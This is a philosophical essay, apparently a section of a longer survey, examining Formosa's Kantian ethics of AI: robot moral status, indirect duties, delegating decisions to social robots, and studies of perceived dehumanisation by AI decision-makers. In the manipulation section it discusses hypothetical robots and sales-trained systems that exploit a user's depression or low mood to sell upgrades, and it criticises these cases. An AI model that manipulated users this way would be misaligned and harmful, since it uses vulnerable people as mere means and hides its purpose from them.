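This suggestion is hard to square with Formosa's Kantian ethics. It weighs the benefit of existing against the wrong of enslavement, but a being with absolute worth is not supposed to be subject to such trade-offs. Formosa holds that even a willing slave's consent is void, so an agent's treatment would not become acceptable because it was glad to exist. White claims that we are morally required to create fully autonomous machines, but Formosa's duties are to persons, and a machine that nobody has built is not a person, so nobody owes it to the machine to build it.

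The suggestion seems right about some creators. Enslaved people have had children knowing that others would enslave them too, and it would be monstrous to accuse those parents of using their children merely as means. The parents were not the enslavers, and they could want their children for the children's own sake. A manufacturer who sells an agent to the person who will enslave it has no such defence.

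### Preventing machines from becoming persons

Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics* (2022), ask whether it is permissible to stop robots from becoming moral persons. They doubt the question will ever arise, because a Kantian agent makes the moral law binding on itself, while a robot's rules come from what Kant called an "alien hand", whether the robot learned them or a programmer wrote them. A robot that could be tempted to do wrong would also need the feelings through which duty affects people, such as conscience and self-respect.

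Benossi and Bernecker think it would be permissible to prevent a robot's moral development, if the question ever arose. Adults must not stunt a child's moral development, because the child is potentially rational. Some Kantians extend moral concern to animals, which have preferences and for which things can be good or bad. Benossi and Bernecker hold that robots have none of these features. They welcome this result, because if robots had rights, people could not make them sacrifice themselves to save human lives.

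This is compatible with Formosa and Ryan's position, because it can be permissible either to create a moral agent or not to. The difficulty concerns a machine that is partway to becoming one. If robots cannot become moral persons, there is nothing to prevent, but if some can, Benossi and Bernecker cannot assume that those robots lack the potential for reason.

Formosa faces the same difficulty because he gives status dignity to beings with a latent capacity for morality. A computer that engineers would have to rebuild before it could act morally is more like the dog in the Finnish example than like Mary. But training changes an AI system gradually, so it is hard to say when rebuilding becomes teaching. Declining to start developing such a system is safer, because there is then no half-developed agent to wrong.

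### Indirect duties

Formosa and Ryan think it could be wrong to treat a humanlike robot as a slave even if the robot has no rights. They adapt Kant's view of animals. Kant said that a man who shoots his dog when it can no longer serve him violates no duty to the dog, but damages his own humanity, which he ought to show to other people.

Flattery (2024), in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, spells out the corresponding argument about robots:

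1. People who regularly mistreat robots that seem sentient become more likely to mistreat humans.
2. We ought to avoid whatever makes us more likely to mistreat humans.
3. So we ought to avoid mistreating such robots.

One objection to the first premise is that people who kick a robot know it feels nothing. Flattery replies that moral reactions do not depend much on such beliefs. The robot ethicist Kate Darling had groups of people play with robot baby dinosaurs for about 45 minutes and later told them to destroy the toys. They all refused, although they did not believe the dinosaurs could feel anything. Flattery worries that repeatedly suppressing such reactions may weaken them.

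These examples are good evidence that people have the reactions. They do not show that suppressing those reactions changes how people treat each other, and Flattery knows of no study that does. Research on violent video games has found links to aggression but no conclusive link to real violence. People who abuse animals are more often violent towards humans, but a lack of empathy might explain both. Surgeons get used to cutting people open, yet they do not seem to become more violent outside the operating theatre.

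Kant's own version of the argument needs less evidence. As Benossi and Bernecker explain, he regarded duties concerning animals as duties to oneself, so weakening one's own moral feelings is wrong even if nobody else suffers for it. Flattery's version aims to protect other people, and readers with no Kantian commitments can accept it. It even assumes that sentience gives a being moral status, which Kant denied.

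Flattery concludes that if robots that seem sentient put people's moral habits at risk, we should make fewer of them, with exceptions for uses such as healthcare. Formosa and Ryan mention social robots that shut down or stop cooperating when someone treats them badly. Such a robot might discourage abuse, but it would also seem more alive. Flattery's priority of making fewer such robots is better, because a company that gives a robot lifelike reactions to pain creates the risk that rules against abuse would then have to control.

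### Moral agents to whom we owe nothing

Formosa and colleagues ask whether people could owe duties to a machine for its own sake, which would make it a moral patient. They consider a bear a moral patient because torturing it for fun would wrong it. But it is not a moral agent, so nobody could justly blame it for stealing campers' food. Floridi and Sanders dismissed the reverse case, an agent that is not a patient, as "utterly unrealistic".

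Formosa and colleagues think that a machine might be a moral agent without being a moral patient. They argue that a machine without consciousness could be a moral agent in a limited way, by weighing competing principles and making well-grounded decisions across many new situations. They find this most plausible for hybrid systems, which learn from examples under the guidance of moral rules. They also argue that only conscious beings are moral patients, because a moral patient must be able to register that its interests have been served or frustrated. Even a "philosophical Vulcan", who has no pleasant or unpleasant feelings, could meet this condition by being aware of a setback.

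They explore the first premise without asserting it. Many philosophers hold that moral deliberation requires consciousness, and on that view the machine would not be a moral agent. Responsibility raises another problem for the premise. Formosa and colleagues define moral agents as beings that others can hold responsible, yet Formosa and Ryan propose holding manufacturers or owners responsible for what an AMA does, much as dog owners are responsible for their dogs. This is a sensible way to compensate crash victims, but it leaves little for the machine to be responsible for. They also suggest refusing to cooperate with machines that are to blame, but such a refusal could not matter to a machine without consciousness.

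The argument also seems to conflict with Formosa's 2017 book, where the capacity for morality confers status dignity. If a machine without consciousness had that capacity, it would have dignity, and people would owe it respect.

The best reconciliation is that the machine's limited moral agency falls short of the capacity for morality that the book has in mind. That capacity has an emotional side, and it gives a person the authority to set ends that count for other people. A machine could judge moral questions well without having any ends of its own, in which case others would have no plans to help it with and no choices of its to defer to. This explains how a program that gives excellent moral advice could lack dignity while a newborn, who cannot advise anyone, has it because she will grow into someone with a life to lead, given ordinary care.

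On this reading, however, dignity depends on having ends, and consciousness matters only if ends require it. If a machine without consciousness set its own ends and could act on principles that others could accept, Formosa's constructivist argument would seem to imply that it has dignity, because the argument is based on practical reason and not on experience. He could reply that nothing can have ends, or a conscience, without being aware of them. But he and Ryan suggest that engineers can code a functional equivalent of guilt, so he would need to explain why a functional equivalent of conscience is not enough. Formosa and colleagues acknowledge that the link between consciousness and moral patiency needs much more defence than they give it.

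## What respect for persons requires of AI design and use

People who build and use machines owe respect to other people, whether or not anyone owes anything to the machines. Formosa develops this point in his 2021 article on social robots, which communicate through speech, gaze and gestures and can appear to express and recognise emotions. He argues that people can gain autonomy by giving a machine more of it, whereas some writers on AI ethics treat autonomy as zero-sum, so that people lose whatever autonomy they hand to machines.

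### Handing decisions to a machine

Formosa distinguishes opt-in, opt-out and no-way-out designs, and a single robot could combine all three. It might give advice about clothes only if its owner asks (opt-in), call the emergency services when it detects a fall unless she cancels within ten seconds (opt-out), and regularly send its location to the manufacturer without letting her stop it (no-way-out). These distinctions can become less clear in practice, because people tend to rely too much on automation. If someone always follows a robot's advice, the robot is in effect making the decision, even though it is formally still theirs.

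In one of Formosa's examples, giving a robot more autonomy also gives its user more. Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself, can ask her robot for a cup of tea while she reads her novel. She chooses to have the tea, but she doesn't control how the robot crosses the room without spilling it or stepping on the cat's tail. A remote-controlled robot would give her that control, but she would have to put down her novel to steer it. With the more autonomous robot, she can spend her time on what she wants to do.

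By contrast, Formosa thinks a woman loses some autonomy if a robot runs her dating app and decides whom she will date, even if she opted in and the robot chooses well, because she has less control over an important part of her life. In 2021 he considered this example less realistic than a robot that screens phone calls, but AI agents can now operate apps for their users.

Whether someone loses autonomy therefore depends on how important the decision is, rather than on the type of design. Sally loses nothing by having no say over the robot's route, while the other woman loses something by opting in. Formosa doesn't say who judges a decision's importance. If each person judges for herself, someone who finds dating tedious could hand it over as happily as Sally hands over the tea. Formosa can't easily reply that she has the wrong values, since his theory lets people pursue whatever they like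 as long as they respect everyone's dignity. He could say instead that a partner affects where she lives, whether she has children and how she spends her evenings, so she gives up a lot of control whatever she thinks of dating.

Sally's robot lets her pursue a valuable end that she otherwise could not. Formosa thinks robots can also strengthen the skills and self-attitudes that autonomy requires. Sally might use the time she saves to read a book on critical reasoning, or gain confidence from a robot that encourages her. The evidence for such benefits is thin. Formosa cites a review that found few good studies, but some signs that social robots reduce anxiety and loneliness in older people. He also cites an experiment in which rejection by a robot lowered people's self-esteem, which suggests that a robot's apparent attitudes can do damage.

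Robots might also help people make more authentic choices. A robot that detected extreme anger in its owner's face and voice could wait before carrying out a drastic order, or go through the pros and cons of a decision with her.

The dating robot could also harm its owner's autonomy. She may pursue fewer valuable ends herself. If she keeps letting the robot decide, she may get worse at making decisions and trust herself less, a form of what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling". Her choices may become less authentic if she feels watched, or if the robot reinforces sexist norms. Formosa mentions that Apple's assistant Siri once answered a sexual insult with "I'd blush if I could". Her autonomy also becomes more vulnerable, since a faulty software update could disable the robot, and she depends on a for-profit company when she might have depended on friends. People who cannot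 afford a robot would miss out on its benefits. The robot might also disrespect its owner's autonomy, most obviously by manipulating her.

### Manipulation

Formosa imagines a robot that detects that its user is depressed and exploits this to sell her an upgrade. He says robots that manipulate people use them as mere means. His test of whether both parties can share the action helps to explain why. An ordinary salesman and his customer both intend a sale, even if they disagree about the price. The depressed woman thinks a companion is giving her advice, while the company is taking advantage of her low mood. She would probably refuse the upgrade if the robot told her it was offering it now because she was less likely to say no.

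A non-Kantian could object that the upgrade wastes her money or makes her feel worse, but the Kantian objection applies even if she enjoys the upgrade and never regrets buying it. The Kantian objection also applies to technology other than robots. Formosa cites a 2017 report on internal Facebook documents, according to which the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure or anxious and could in principle have used this to target advertising. He thinks robots might manipulate people more effectively because they are physically present.

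Many deliberate influences are harmless. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised nudging, which steers people towards better choices without forbidding the alternatives. They distinguish nudges that prompt reflection from nudges that bypass it. A reminder to think carefully before a large purchase prompts reflection, while placing a product at eye level bypasses it. Formosa finds the reminder much less worrying because it leaves the person to decide for her own reasons. He accepts that there can be good reasons to bypass reflection, as when a government automatically enrols people in a beneficial scheme, but he thinks this raises concerns about paternalism.

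In one of Formosa's examples, a robot does both. It first bolsters its owner's sense of self-worth, because people are more open to critical reflection afterwards, and then points out a possible bias in her reasoning. The praise works on her mood, but its purpose is to get her to think. It may be more useful to ask whether an influence would still work if the person knew about it. The robot could tell her why it began with praise, and she could still consider the criticism, whereas the company selling the upgrade needs her not to know what it is doing. This question also fits Formosa's test for using people, which does not depend on which mental system an action engages.

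Social robots in general may fail this test, since much of their appeal depends on people responding to them as if they had feelings. Formosa says that if this deception is unethical, it also disrespects people's autonomy by giving them false beliefs. Focus groups for *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) likewise thought that respecting users' dignity involves not tricking them into treating a robot's behaviour as human. However, the encouragement meant to build Sally's confidence depends on the same response. The conflict is less serious if people can respond to a robot without being fooled by it, as they did with Darling's robot dinosaurs, because a robot may then still cheer Sally up without ever claiming to care about her.

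### How a machine can disrespect someone

A robot that is not an agent has no attitude towards anyone, so it is not obvious how it could disrespect its owner. Formosa argues that people who intentionally design a robot to manipulate its users express their own disrespect through it. Similarly, a landlord might express contempt for tenants by fitting a lock that keeps them out of their own building.

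This answer works less well when nobody planned the manipulation. A company might train a system to increase sales, and the system might learn to exploit the fact that people buy more when they feel low. Formosa advises designers to avoid unintentional manipulation too, but he does not explain why it would be disrespectful. The most natural explanation is that a company that rewards a system for sales and never checks how it gets them is careless about its customers' authority over their own lives, much as a driver who does not look out for pedestrians is careless about their safety.

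Formosa advises users to pay attention to how often they hand decisions over to machines, and how significant those decisions are. They should know that people tend to rely too much on machines, and adults should remind children that robots do not really care about them. Designers should consider what attitudes their robots will seem to express to people from different cultures. They should also encourage reflection and limit nudges that bypass it. Society needs to consider how robots respond to abuse, whether they perpetuate oppressive norms, and how to protect privacy.

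Formosa thinks protecting privacy probably requires regulation. The "transparency paradox", which he cites from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, supports this view. A privacy policy simple enough to understand misrepresents what happens to the data, while an accurate one is too complex for most people to follow. Educating users cannot solve this, because even a careful reader cannot give informed consent to either policy.

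### Two experiments on how people feel

Formosa has also studied whether people feel that AI treats them with respect. In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) asked 478 people in North America to imagine themselves as patients in two or three short scenarios. In some scenarios, a healthcare professional or an AI app did or did not diagnose them with an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer. In others, the professional or the app granted or refused them a kidney or a ventilator. The human and the AI used the same data.

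Participants felt more dehumanised by the AI whatever it decided. On a five-point scale, the average dehumanisation score was 3.31 when an AI granted the kidney or ventilator and 3.01 when a human refused it. Participants also felt that a human treated them more respectfully in making a diagnosis, whatever the result. When the decision was about a kidney or ventilator, how respectfully they felt treated did not differ significantly between human and AI, but they felt better treated if they got what they needed.

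Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022), in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, ran a similar experiment on 446 people, who imagined working for a professional services firm. A manager or an algorithm made a decision about hiring, training, a bonus, work allocation, promotion or dismissal. The average scores, again out of five, were:

| Decision | Respectful treatment | Dehumanisation |
|---|---|---|
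| Favourable, by a manager | 3.88 | 2.53 |
| Favourable, by an AI | 3.29 | 3.42 |
| Unfavourable, by a manager | 3.06 | 3.05 |
| Unfavourable, by an AI | 2.92 | 3.62 |

People found good news from an AI more respectful than bad news from a manager, but also more dehumanising. The medical paper's conclusion that people consistently see AI as dehumanising is a little strong. Average dehumanisation scores for AI across the two experiments ranged from 3.17 to 3.62, not far above the midpoint of the scale.

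Self-interest also affected the answers. In the workplace experiment, the scenarios described the same data regardless of who made the decision or what the outcome was. Yet participants who got what they wanted were much more likely to praise the decision as data-driven, while those who did not were more likely to complain that the data was irrelevant or incomplete. In a further 13% or so of the comments about AI, participants said it could neither respect nor disrespect anyone. On Formosa's theory, this is true of the AI itself, but an employer can still show disrespect by using it.

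Formosa and colleagues connect the medical results with Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a person has dignity and cannot be replaced in this way. An algorithm that reduces patients to scores makes those with the same score interchangeable. A doctor who ranks patients by a points system does the same, and one participant complained of being "treated as a number in an equation" after a human refused them treatment. The complaint is about a way of making decisions that both humans and machines can use.

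### What later studies add

Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and neither told participants how accurate the AI was. People who disliked its decisions may have assumed it made more mistakes. To separate the two concerns, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers choose between pairs of hiring systems. The systems varied in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants and what applicants could do about it. Involving a human made people 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system, about the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

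The right to have a human review a rejection added 16 points, and this effect hardly changed with the system's error rate. If people wanted reviews only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more in systems that made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues think the results are consistent with job seekers valuing procedure partly for its own sake. This fits the Kantian idea that people have a standing that an efficient system could still ignore. The evidence isn't conclusive, because participants did not know how well the reviews worked and may have doubted that they would correct many mistakes.

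Other studies also find that people want humans in charge. CUHK Business School describes three experiments by Choi Sungwoo, Shin Hyejo and Kim Hyunsu, in which nearly 700 people reacted more negatively to AI decisions about promotions and performance reviews than to human ones. *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (2026) reports interviews with 36 patients and people supporting them, 30 of whom wanted to be able to trust their doctors with the final decision.

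Leaving a doctor in charge may not be enough to reassure people. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even when they used it only for administration. Using AI for paperwork does not mean treating patients with less respect, so these ratings probably reflect a general distrust of AI.

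### Feeling disrespected and being disrespected

People can be wrong about whether someone has disrespected them. The depressed woman may feel that her robot is the only one who understands her, even though the company behind it is using her as a mere means. An applicant who loses a job to a better candidate may feel insulted by a manager who treated everyone properly. The surveys therefore cannot establish whether AI decisions are disrespectful.

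*When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (2026) found that giving algorithmic managers human-like traits can soften workers' reactions to broken promises. An employer could also use such traits to make workers feel better while continuing to break its promises. The paper acknowledges that encouraging workers to treat algorithms as humans might undermine accountability.

Feelings still matter to respect because, Formosa thinks, people who internalise disrespect can lose some of the self-attitudes that autonomy requires. He also thinks that whether people are being used usually depends on their actual consent. If many applicants object to being rejected by a machine, an employer cannot treat their applying as consent, since they may need the job. Offering a human review would give them some say without requiring the employer to abandon AI.

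### Other Kantian approaches

Like Formosa, Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, base AI ethics on dignity and hold humans responsible for what machines do. But they argue for this responsibility from a much stronger claim about persons, that a person must be a living animal with a conscious mind. On their view, other species could have dignity but no computer could. Formosa's constructivism does not rule out a machine with dignity in advance.

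Hanna and Kazim also argue against anyone who denies that dignity exists. They ask whether such a sceptic could rationally consent to being beheaded merely for the colour of their skin. The sceptic will say no, and Hanna and Kazim think any adequate reason for saying so must appeal to the sceptic's own dignity. But the sceptic could refuse because they want to go on living, which is a good reason and does not commit them to any view about dignity.

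Hanna and Kazim's view has a clearer implication for the ventilator case. They hold that each person's worth is infinitely above any price, but that saving two people is still twice as good as saving one. A hospital could then save as many patients as possible without putting a price on any of them. But Hanna and Kazim compare dignity to the infinite numbers of the mathematician Georg Cantor, and doubling one of Cantor's infinite cardinal numbers gives the same number. On that comparison, two people would be worth no more than one. Hanna and Kazim need a different reason for saving the greater number, perhaps that each patient has an equal claim to help.

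A more recent dispute concerns everyday use of chatbots. Tim Aylsworth and Clinton Castro argued in 2024 that students who use ChatGPT to write humanities essays violate a duty to cultivate their own humanity. Sticker (2026), in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use*, thinks the Formula of Humanity is more useful for prohibiting us from treating other people merely as means. Aylsworth and Castro (2026), in *Using AI, Using Humanity*, reply to several of Sticker's objections, including that their argument would absurdly require every student to specialise in the humanities.

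Formosa's ethics can accommodate both concerns because it includes duties to oneself as well as to others. Kantians usually think people have wide choice in how to develop their abilities, so a student could develop hers by studying physics. This answers the charge of absurdity, but it also makes it harder to condemn a student for handing over a single essay. The objection is stronger if she hands over so much that she stops learning to think for herself. Readers who do not believe in duties to oneself could still call this unwise, but they would have no reason to call it a moral failing.

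Sticker argues that AI could threaten both some workers' status as ends and their ability to function on their own terms. Formosa's 2021 advice is less helpful here, because it is mostly for people who choose to use a robot and can decide what to delegate to it. Employees seldom choose the software that assesses them, and their employer usually decides whether they can opt out.
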